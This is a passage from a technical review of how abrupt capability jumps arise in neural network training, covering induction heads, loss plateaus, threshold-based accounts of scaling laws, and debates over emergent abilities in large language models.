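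Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In experiments, only three of these mattered: one links each label to the item before it, one finds the label whose item matches the question, and one outputs that label. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed at almost the same time as in unrestricted training. The three grow in a fixed order, and the total training time is proportional to the square of the context length. This is plausibly because attention starts out spread over the whole context, so the signal from the right label is weak.

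Longer contexts had the opposite effect in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, where induction heads formed after fewer steps. Differences between the tasks could explain this. A longer piece of natural text contains more repetitions, and the model learns from predicting every token. In the simplified task, a longer context only adds more wrong labels to a single question.

Neither experiment involves a known hard phase. The rule to be learned is to find the previous occurrence and copy what followed, which a programmer can write in a few lines. The rule is also the same in every text, so there is no large family of possible answers to search. The N² result describes gradient training on one architecture from zero weights and doesn't limit other algorithms.

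Some evidence suggests that progress builds up before the jump. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, not concentrated just before the heads appeared. Influential examples from earlier or later stages still contributed when researchers moved them into the window where the heads form. The heads kept developing even when the model was not trained on 95 percent of the examples in that window. These results fit a gradual accumulation of signal better than reliance on a few decisive examples.

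Some changes in attention are gradual. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared induction heads with *attention sinks*, heads that direct much of their attention to the first token, in models with about a billion active parameters. In two models trained on the same data set, the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens, while the attention sinks were half formed only after 264 billion in one model and 419 billion in the other. The sinks formed abruptly in the first model but gradually in the second, which had a different architecture, and in another model trained on different data.

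### Loss plateaus on algorithmic tasks

Plateaus are easier to study on tasks with a known correct procedure. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to fill in missing entries of 7 × 7 matrices. Each matrix had rank at most 2, so every row is a combination of the same two rows. The researchers hid about 30 percent of the entries. That usually leaves about 34 visible, and 24 numbers are enough to specify such a matrix.

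Each training step used 256 new matrices. For about 15,000 steps, or 3.8 million matrices, the model copied the visible entries and predicted zero for the missing ones. Its mean squared error on the missing entries was about 0.22, as expected from predicting zero. Then the loss fell suddenly, and this error ended at about 0.013.

The task has a standard efficient solution, *nuclear norm minimization*, which finds the matrix that matches the visible entries and has the smallest sum of singular values. It needs no training examples, and a slightly relaxed version had an error of about 0.04 on missing entries. The trained transformer is therefore more accurate, but its long plateau is not evidence of a hard phase.

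Gopalani and colleagues then retrained one part of the model at a time from random weights, keeping the other parts fixed at their final values. Neither the token embeddings, which represent the numbers, nor the layers that process each position separately had a plateau, but the attention layers still did. The positional embeddings, which tell the model where each entry sits in the matrix, took almost 40,000 steps, far longer than training the whole model. Having most of the solution already can therefore make the rest harder for gradient descent to find.

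The token embeddings were already arranged by sign and size before the drop, but the positional embeddings formed clusters only afterward. Increasing the depth from four to six layers shortened the plateau, while going to 8 or 12 layers added little. Matrices of higher rank delayed the drop. A network with a width of 64 never became accurate, so size was a limit there. The researchers give no lower bound for the task, and the long delay for positional embeddings suggests that the parts are hard to train together.

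A simpler task makes the role of attention clearer. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head to add neighboring numbers. The input has 16 numbers from 1 to 16. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the remainder when the sum of two neighboring inputs is divided by 17.

The model learned the first output quickly, but the others stayed mostly wrong. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely moved while the share of attention on the correct inputs rose steadily, much like the hidden progress on sparse parity. To test whether attention caused the delay, Gopalani and Hu changed it directly:

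| Change to training | Effect on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the correct inputs by 10 | Shorter |
| Multiply it by 0.5 or 0.2 | Longer |
| Start with the final attention weights and embeddings | No clear plateau |
| Start with the final weights of the layer after attention | Plateau remains |
| Start with the final embeddings and output layer | Plateau remains |

This is good evidence that the model spends the plateau searching for the right positions. But the search is small, because a program given the rule that each output is the sum of two inputs modulo 17 has only 120 pairs to check for each output, and about five sequences are nearly always enough to find all the right pairs. The model trains on 256 sequences in its first step. The plateau therefore comes from the training method, and Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention takes so long to learn.

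The model's outputs were also highly repetitive during the plateau, and its internal states at different positions became almost parallel. Real language models go through a similar stage. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model, the average similarity between states (where 1 means exactly parallel) fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The shared pattern doesn't prove that both delays have the same cause.

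### When new regression tasks become solvable

A model can also change suddenly as its training data becomes more varied. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) studied transformers that read several input-output pairs from a linear rule and predict the output for another input. During pretraining, the rules came from a fixed set of M rules. The researchers varied M while keeping the total number of sequences at 128 million, then tested the model on rules outside the set.

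With up to about 64 rules, the model behaved as if it had memorized them and was working out which one the prompt used. It could not solve new tasks. With enough rules, it learned a general method that worked on rules it had never seen.

None of this requires a hard phase. Ridge regression, a standard method for fitting linear rules, can solve a new task directly from the pairs in the prompt. With 64 rules, each one appears about 2 million times in training, and memorizing them gives the lowest possible training error. The training data doesn't favor a model that also works on other rules, so missing information is the closest of the five explanations.

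At larger M, memorizing the set would still give the lowest training error. The model solves new tasks because it does not reach that optimum. The difficulty of training therefore helps here, whereas it hurts in a hard phase.

The paper describes the change as an "algorithmic phase transition", meaning a switch from one procedure to another. This use of the term is unrelated to the algorithmic threshold. The researchers also varied the number of sequences per task to see how the change depends on the amount of data, a standard physics test called *finite-size scaling*.

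### Rules withheld from training

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests whether a transformer can infer part of a rule that its training never shows directly. The task uses a row of 101 bits. At each time step, every bit becomes the XOR of itself and its two neighbors. Gray hid the result for one of the eight possible three-bit patterns by ignoring the model's errors wherever that pattern occurred.

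The two-layer model had to predict four steps ahead, using its own predictions as input for the next step. A wrong guess for the hidden pattern could then cause errors at later positions that did count. Comparing the hidden pattern with similar ones doesn't help, because changing any single bit reverses the XOR.

Gray ran ten random seeds for each of the eight patterns and counted a run as successful if it reached at least 70 percent accuracy on the hidden pattern. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all on two patterns. For the other six patterns, Gray then trained for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Four of these six went from no successes in ten runs to ten successes in ten.

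These numbers are evidence against pure luck. If each run had the same small chance of finding the rule on every pass, a success rate of 47 in 60 after 220 passes would imply about 18 successes after 50, and the chance of seeing none would be around one in a billion. Most of the early failures were probably runs that needed more time, as with the single neuron on phase retrieval at δ = 10. Seeds still differed, so the starting weights or other random choices also affect whether a run succeeds in the time available.

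The information needed to find the rule was available throughout. Gray treated each hidden result in a row as a separate unknown, which gave about 12.5 unknowns on average, and found that two time steps gave about 31 equations. Gaussian elimination then recovered every hidden result. A learner that already knows the other seven entries has an even easier task, because it only has to test both values of the one missing bit.

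For the XOR rule, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible patterns passed about 85 percent. According to Gray, errors caused by the hidden pattern are hard to detect while the model's other predictions are still unreliable. Experiments with a more complicated rule suggest that this indirect signal is important. All ten runs succeeded when the model passed its predicted probabilities to the next step, one succeeded when it rounded them to 0 or 1, and none did when it predicted only a single step.

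With the same rule, all ten runs succeeded when 14 of its 32 patterns were hidden, and none did when 16 were hidden. The runs with 16 hidden may have failed because the remaining data contained too little information. Gray's equation solver can't rule this out, since it covers only the XOR rule. Checking all 65,536 ways to fill in the 16 missing entries would show whether the data determines the answer.

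In Gray's second benchmark, runs did not split cleanly into successes and failures. Gray withheld one pair of operations from a set of 49 and had the model compute chains of two operations. Average accuracy ranged from 9 to 73 percent across the withheld pairs. For seven of these pairs, Gray also reports results for a simple program that estimates each operation's table from the training examples and tries every pair. It scored at least 99 percent, so the transformer's errors again come from its training, not from a lack of data.

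### A claimed phase transition in a small language model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make a broader claim about ordinary text. They trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. In five runs, they repeatedly generated text and classified each word as correct if it appeared in the training text and incorrect otherwise.

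Around epoch 240, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. The training and validation losses showed no comparable change.

Hong and Hong's main evidence is the *dispersion*, a count's variance divided by its mean. They counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words. For correct words, the dispersion started near 1 and ended below it, while for incorrect words it rose toward 1. They interpret this reversal as a reorganization inside the model.

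A fixed window can produce the same reversal without any sudden change. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The dispersion is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. If p rises gradually from 5 to 90 percent, the dispersion falls from 0.95 to 0.10 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.90 for incorrect ones. The paper's other main statistic, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, would also change as p rises. Several of the paper's measures may therefore reflect the same improvement, which weakens the case that they confirm one another.

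This calculation doesn't explain why the dispersion for correct words briefly moved back toward 1 around epochs 230 to 250. A temporary rise in errors could have caused this, and would fit the peak in the number of distinct incorrect words. The text generation method could also exaggerate small changes in probability. Hong and Hong describe it as greedy, meaning that it always picks the most likely next character. If the probability of "u" after "yo" rises from 49 to 51 percent and overtakes that of a space, the output switches from never writing "you" to always writing it.

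In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper as a system grows and is truly abrupt only in the limit of infinite size. Hong and Hong tested one model size and left finite-size scaling to future work. So far, "phase transition" in their paper means that several curves bend at about the same time. Because the loss is smooth and the measures can amplify gradual gains, the way performance was scored explains the apparent jump at least as well as a phase transition does.

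### Search without algorithmic hardness

The sum task gives the clearest support for a search barrier during training, because attention improves while the loss is flat and supplying the right attention removes the plateau. Induction heads probably involve a similar search, since the model must connect several parts before it can copy the right token. The model also trains for a long time without visible success on the withheld XOR rule, but much of the difficulty there is getting a useful training signal through several predictions.

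The matrix completion results suggest that the plateau has more to do with coordinating parts of the network, and the regression experiment concerns which solution training favors. A simple program or standard method can solve each of the five tasks, so none of these experiments links a plateau to algorithmic hardness.

A harder version of the sum task could test for that link. Each output would be the sum of k inputs at secret positions, and researchers would increase both k and the total number of positions. With 6 secret positions out of 60, there are about 50 million possible sets instead of 120. The case for a common cause would be much stronger if the plateau grew at the rate that SQ bounds predict for parity-like problems and changes to the training recipe did not remove that growth.

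## How many sharp thresholds add up to a smooth scaling law

A larger model's total loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly, as small transformers can, because each skill affects only a small part of the total. A *scaling law* describes such a smooth curve with a fitted relation, usually a power law, between a model's loss and its size, amount of data or computation.

### From thresholds to a power law

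Suppose each example in a data set requires exactly one skill from a long list. Skill j has frequency p proportional to j^−(1+a), with a > 0, so skills further down the list are rarer. A network learns nothing about a skill until it has seen c examples of it, and then learns it completely.

After n examples, skill j has appeared about n × p times. The network has learned the skills that have appeared at least c times, and there are about J = (n/c)^(1/(1+a)) of these, ignoring a constant factor. The remaining loss is the combined frequency of all the skills after J, which is proportional to J^−a, so the loss falls as n^(−a/(1+a)).

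With a = 0.5, ten times as much data gives 4.6 times as many skills and multiplies the loss by 0.46. If c is 800, a model can learn about 61 skills from a million examples, which leaves 9.8 percent of the initial loss, and 284 skills from ten million, which leaves 4.5 percent. The 62nd skill accounts for only 0.08 percent of examples, so learning it removes less than a hundredth of the remaining loss, which is too small a jump to notice on a plot of the total loss.

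The exponent does not depend on c. If training needed 100 times as many examples per skill as an exhaustive search, the loss at a given n would be 4.6 times higher, but the curve would have the same slope. The slope of a scaling law therefore does not show whether the individual skills have a statistical-computational gap.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed this explanation for real networks in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They call the skills *quanta* and assume that a network learns them in order of usefulness. They also assume that every skill uses the same number of weights, so the number of skills is proportional to the network's size and the loss falls as size^−a. The exponent for data should then be smaller than a. If a = 0.5, the exponent for data is 0.33.

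They tested the idea on *multitask sparse parity*, which combines 500 parity problems. Each problem has its own three secret bits among the same 100, and extra input bits show which problem applies. The problems' frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. When they trained networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly.

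The measured exponents matched the theory only roughly. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured 0.45. Learning time grew as p^−0.81 instead of the expected p^−1, so rare parities took less extra time to learn. Using the measured scaling in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35. The limited number of parities probably explains some of the remaining gap, since the curve steepens as the network runs out of parities to learn.

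### Predicting when each skill appears

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) replaces the network with a model simple enough to solve. Each skill's strength is the product of two weights, each of which grows at a rate proportional to the other. The strength therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and more frequent skills rise sooner. The model has the same exponents for data and size as the quantization model. The exponent for computation is a/(2+a) when size and training time are best balanced.

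This model has the skills built in, whereas a real network has to find the secret bits. To allow for this, the team fitted the model to a real network learning one parity with three secret bits out of 32. The network needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons, and took about 22 times as long as the unadjusted model.

With these values, the model predicted roughly when a network would learn each of five such parities as the data, training time or width increased. In this test, a was 0.6, so the fifth parity was 13 times rarer than the first. If learning a parity takes 800 examples of it, the network should need about 1,350 examples in total to learn the first and about 17,700 to learn the fifth. In a small transformer, learning time also grew with rank at the predicted rate.

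As the data increased, real networks went from failure to success more abruptly than the model did. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in more common skills. The experiment also used only five skills, which is too few to test a power law, so it is mainly evidence about when individual jumps happen.

These jumps occur at training thresholds, not at the edge of a hard phase, because an exhaustive search would need to check only 4,960 subsets for each parity.

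### A proof for shallow networks

The skills cannot interfere with one another in the solvable model, but in a real network they share neurons, so learning one could disrupt another. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* that the jumps still add up to a power law in a network with one hidden layer, trained in one pass over the data.

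The label is a sum of many functions, each with its own hidden direction, and the directions are mutually perpendicular. Every example involves all the skills, which differ in strength rather than frequency. The j-th function has a weight proportional to j^−b, with b above 0.5. Each function is even and has an information exponent above 2, as He₄ does, so the network has a long search phase for every direction. As with He₃, the delay comes largely from one-pass training, since other efficient methods can find a single such direction from far fewer examples.

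Finding direction j takes about j^b times as long as finding the first, and each search ends abruptly. Finding direction j lowers the squared error by an amount proportional to j^(−2b). The loss at time t is the sum of these amounts over the directions not yet found, which is proportional to t^(−(2b−1)/b). With b = 0.8, training ten times as long finds 18 times as many directions and multiplies the loss by 0.18.

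Because the starting weights are tiny, the neurons hardly affect one another during the search. Once a neuron has learned a direction, the error along it vanishes, so that direction no longer attracts other neurons. In a simulation with d = 2,048 and 1,024 directions, the best loss for a given amount of computation fell at close to the predicted rate. The simulation used exact average gradients, so it did not test the effect of sampling noise.

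### When some skills are harder than others

So far, every skill has had the same threshold c. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) drop this assumption and argue that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. The difficulty depends on what the network already knows. Computing x⁸, for example, is easier for a network that can already square a number.

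If rarer skills are also harder, the curve is flatter. When skill j needs a number of examples proportional to j^h, the data exponent falls from a/(1+a) to a/(1+a+h). The table shows the effect of ten times as much data when a = 0.5.

| h | Number of skills multiplied by | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal difficulty) | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.72 |

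Minniti and colleagues tested the exponents only for h = 0. The exponents they measured for size were within 6 percent of the theory. The exponents for data were off by 10 to 27 percent and depended on which part of the curve was fitted. In a separate test with 64 two-bit parities, the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the median drop for a single parity.

They also trained networks on pairs of tasks, a simpler task and a composite task that builds on it. When the two were about equally common, the network learned the simpler task first. When the composite task was five times as common, the network usually learned it directly. The order of learning therefore depends on how common each task is in the data as well as on how the tasks are related.

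Skills may also vary irregularly in difficulty. A four-bit parity among 100 bits needs about 100 times as many examples as a three-bit one, by the d^(k−1) rule for parity. With a = 0.5, a 100-fold increase in the examples needed would move the tenth most common skill to about 215th place in the order of learning.

If such hard skills are scattered evenly through the list, they don't change the slope. Suppose one skill in ten needs 1,000 times the usual amount of data. For large n, the loss is then 1.9 times higher, but it falls at the same rate. The curve can therefore be smooth even if many skills are hard, provided that each one is rare. A common hard skill would cause a visible drop. If only the fifth most common skill needed 1,000 times the usual 800 examples of it, the total loss would suddenly halve at around 23 million examples of all skills combined.

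Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on standard text mixed with two artificial tasks at chosen frequencies. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did. Only the larger models learned to solve unseen modular addition examples, and only when the task was fairly common.

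The team then kept the total number of comparison examples the same but delivered them in bursts up to 100 batches apart. The longer gaps made the model worse at the task. Huang and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training on common text can overwrite what a model has learned about a rare task before the task appears again. They found less interference in larger models. A fixed threshold c is therefore too simple, because the number of examples a model needs depends on its size and on their spacing.

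### Looking for quanta in a language model

Michaud and colleagues also looked for separate skills in Pythia, a family of open language models. Across six models, the loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083, but a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. If a is 0.083, ten times as much data would give 8.4 times as many skills but lower the loss by only 16 percent.

The theory then predicts that skill frequencies fall as j^−1.083. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. They computed the gradient of the loss for each token and grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same internal mechanism for them. Many groups made sense, including one in which the model was continuing a sequence of numbers.

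Michaud and colleagues ranked the groups by size and found that the sizes fell roughly as j^−1.24. They estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2 and consider the result compatible with the theory. But the measurement implies that a is 0.24, while the theory predicts 0.083, and the uncertainty is more than twice the predicted value. On multitask parity, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The selected tokens also contribute very little to the average loss, because the model already predicts them well. The measured exponent is therefore weak evidence for the power law in skill frequencies.

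The loss on individual tokens was also inconclusive. On some tokens it dropped suddenly at one model size, but more often it fell gradually over several sizes. The quantization model can explain gradual improvement by assuming that several skills contribute to the same token, but with that assumption almost any curve fits the theory. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sudden drops could be due to chance.

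### The same power law without thresholds

The main objection to the threshold account is that simpler models produce the same power laws without any jumps. *Linear models* predict a weighted sum of fixed features. *Kernel methods* compare inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. In both, the error splits into independent components, and gradient descent shrinks each one exponentially from the first step. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes how the scaling exponents follow from the *spectrum*, the list of these components' strengths.

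To compare the two accounts directly, suppose component j contributes p to the initial loss and shrinks at rate p, with p again proportional to j^−(1+a). The total loss at time t is the sum of p × e^(−pt) over all components. Components with pt well above 1 have almost vanished, while those with pt well below 1 have hardly changed. The boundary is at about j = t^(1/(1+a)), so the loss falls as t^(−a/(1+a)), the same exponent as before. With a = 0.5, ten times as much training again multiplies the loss by 0.46.

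The individual learning curves can have almost any shape without changing the scaling law's exponent, as long as each component's progress depends only on p × t and its error eventually falls faster than the total loss. A smooth scaling law is therefore not evidence that individual components are learned in sudden jumps.

In their proof for shallow networks, Ren and colleagues find that when they adjust the learning rate to the number of examples, their exponent for data equals the known exponent for gradient descent on linear models. They emphasize that the mechanism is different, but we can't tell the two mechanisms apart from the exponent alone.

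Scaling laws may not require power-law structure in the data either. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs and found scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no such structure. The exponent can also depend on the network. In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, Watanabe (2026) found that extra layers make the loss fall faster for tasks with a difficult spectrum but leave the exponent unchanged for easy ones.

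These results limit what researchers can conclude from a formula that fits well. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to derive a formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of unique text. Its reasoning is that repeated text adds no new rare skills. But the formula could be accurate even if the language model learned every skill gradually.

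### Measurements that could distinguish the accounts

The clearest difference is in the learning curve for a single skill. When an error shrinks exponentially, the first 90 percent of the improvement takes 22 times as long as the first 10 percent. In the two-weight model of Nam and colleagues, the ratio is only about 1.9 if the skill starts at one-thousandth of its final strength. To see the difference, researchers need many checkpoints and a continuous measure such as loss, not a pass-or-fail score.

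Changing a skill's frequency is less informative, because in both accounts a skill that is ten times as common takes a tenth of the time to learn. The relation between the exponents for model size and training steps doesn't distinguish the accounts either. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "domino" model, in which each skill starts to improve only after the previous one is complete. The domino model predicts equal exponents for size and steps, while the quantization model predicts a smaller one for steps. In Pythia, the exponent was 0.083 for size and between 0.037 and 0.06 for steps. This favors learning skills in parallel, although the exponent for steps is lower than the 0.077 that the quantization model predicts. A linear model also learns its components in parallel and predicts the same relation, so the comparison can't show whether skills have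 thresholds.

Individual skills are hard to isolate in natural text. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the change in loss along separate directions in weight space, then grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In both arithmetic and English text, they found groups with sudden improvements that did not show up in the total loss. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a training run in which a model learning to fill in missing words improved suddenly on phrases while its overall loss fell smoothly.

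These findings are better evidence for hidden jumps than any scaling exponent is, but they don't show that jumps account for most of the fall in loss. Grouping examples by how their loss changed could also make random fluctuations look like a shared breakthrough. Researchers could check this by following the same groups of examples in a new training run.

Published benchmark results are unlikely to settle the question. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) analyzes how scores on 29 tasks changed during training and concludes that these scores aren't enough to identify the mechanism. The tasks differ in difficulty, format and how often the training data covers them, and some depend on others. The paper calls for experiments that change one factor at a time and repeat each run with several random seeds.

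Huang and colleagues came close to such an experiment by adding an artificial task to the training text. Researchers could vary the number of training examples and measure the loss on unseen ones. If there is a threshold, the loss should hardly change until the number of examples approaches it, whereas a linear model should improve a little from the start.

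## Abrupt capability jumps in large language models

Researchers call a language model's ability *emergent* when smaller models score near chance on a task and scores rise quickly among larger ones. Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues popularized the term in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which collected many such cases. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it.

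Under that definition, a jump must be both sharp and unpredictable. A jump can be sharp without being unpredictable, since even a steep curve can be predicted if its formula is known.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that most of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. The arithmetic is that of the ten-step example in the introduction, with tokens in place of steps. For a ten-token answer with independent errors:

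| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes an average of three errors from a ten-token answer but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 removes an average of half an error and adds 25 points.

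Small test sets make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.60 gets about 0.6 percent of answers right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test more than half the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abrupt jumps depend on how performance is measured, using four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers with four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. On a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model scored above zero on exact match.

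"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that researchers wrote to test language models. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two scores. A more direct test used LaMDA, a Google model that showed jumps on the multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities the model gives to the options.

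*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) gives a more recent example. On a set of Korean reasoning problems, the scores of 19 models stayed near zero as training computation increased, then rose sharply between EXAONE-3.5-32B and Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B is smaller but was trained on three times as much text. The last step of some problems is a simple division, which nobody considers an emergent ability, so the paper attributes the jump to errors that accumulate over the steps.

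A jump that comes from the scoring method can still matter in practice. A program with one wrong line may not run, so the exact-match score is the relevant one for its user.

Wei and colleagues had already checked in 2022 whether scoring explained the jumps. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. But partial credit does not always make a score proportional to the number of errors. BLEU, one of those measures, rewards matching runs of up to four words, so it also rises steeply as word-by-word accuracy improves. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more critical of the scoring explanation and reports that jumps persist under other scores on tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes some of the reported jumps to the choice of score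 but says that others also appear in continuous measures.

### Tasks that take off at a given loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report the best-known jumps of this second kind in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's scores on 12 benchmarks with its pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token.

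Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 11 percent on the actual next token. Scores then began to improve. Two of the four, MMLU and C-Eval, consist of multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese. The others are GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and its Chinese translation.

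All-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the jumps on MMLU and C-Eval. Du and colleagues measured the probability the models assigned to the right option, and it also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. A model that picks one of four options at random with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that assigns 25 percent to each option scores 0.75, which is much better, although neither has any information about which option is right.

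The researchers did not report this check for GSM8K. Its problems require several correct steps, and only the right final number earns credit, so scoring could explain more of that jump.

All four benchmarks have the same loss threshold, which is puzzling because the thresholds should differ if each task had its own search problem. Perhaps the models first had to learn something that all four tasks share. This shared element can't be only the multiple-choice format, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four benchmarks are simply harder than the rest.

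Different abilities can appear at different losses, even within one task. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), transformers learned to recall and continue sequences seen earlier in the prompt. One part of this ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and another at slightly over 0.1. Larger models acquired both parts after fewer examples, but the losses at which the parts appeared were similar for nearly all model sizes.

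A loss threshold shows that model size alone doesn't decide when a task becomes solvable, because a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more data. It doesn't show why performance improves at that point, which could be the end of a search phase or the loss at which a model has learned enough common facts to use a few rare ones. Developers also can't use the threshold as a warning until some model has crossed it, because the flat scores above a loss of 2.2 don't indicate where improvement will start.

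### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Most scaling plots show one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this can make a gradual change look like a jump. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

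As the models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of runs that succeeded rose much more gradually. To see how the abrupt switch can mislead, suppose the chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five successive sizes. If we train one model at each size, there is a 57 percent chance that the plot shows one clean jump, from failure at all the smaller sizes to success at all the larger ones, and the size at which that jump appears is largely luck.

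The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so the split was not due to scoring.

These experiments help distinguish between some of the five explanations in the introduction. No single-layer model handled the longer numbers, however wide it was, which suggests that one layer is too few. Some three-layer models succeeded, so the failure of others with the same architecture and the same kind of data must come from training. The smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most did, so a plot with one run per size would overestimate how large a model has to be.

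Training large language models hundreds of times is too expensive, so one study approximated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B. It reset the model's last attention layer and output layer to random weights, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero on MMLU. At 10 percent, one group of runs stayed near zero and the other scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all runs scored around 25 percent or better. The loss on MMLU answers also formed separate groups at 10 percent, but the overall training loss did not.

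A score near zero is worse than guessing, which gives 25 percent on MMLU. The runs in the low group failed to produce valid answers, so this experiment mainly shows that learning an answer format can depend on luck, and it is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

In another of their experiments, the split between runs has more to do with missing information. Small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, the correct one based on grammatical structure and a simpler one based on word order. With six layers, most runs scored 100 percent on sentences that distinguish the rules, but some scored 0 percent because they consistently applied the wrong rule. More search would not have settled which rule was right, because the question examples fit both.

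*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) reports similar variation in Pythia language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each test was a single prompt, such as a repeated sequence for the model to continue. Some seeds never learned the repetition task at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The successful runs learned it at widely varying times, and larger models learned it sooner on average. In each of these runs, the probability of the correct token stayed low and then rose sharply between consecutive saved checkpoints, so scoring doesn't explain these jumps either.

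### How well smaller models predict larger ones

Extrapolating benchmark scores often fails, though not always because of abrupt jumps. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that predicted scores from pretraining loss. Only 18 (39 percent) followed the simple curve that such predictions assume. The other 28 included tasks with sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks where scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

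An irregular curve is not always a property of the task, because the same task could also behave differently in different studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that offered a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity but don't remove it.

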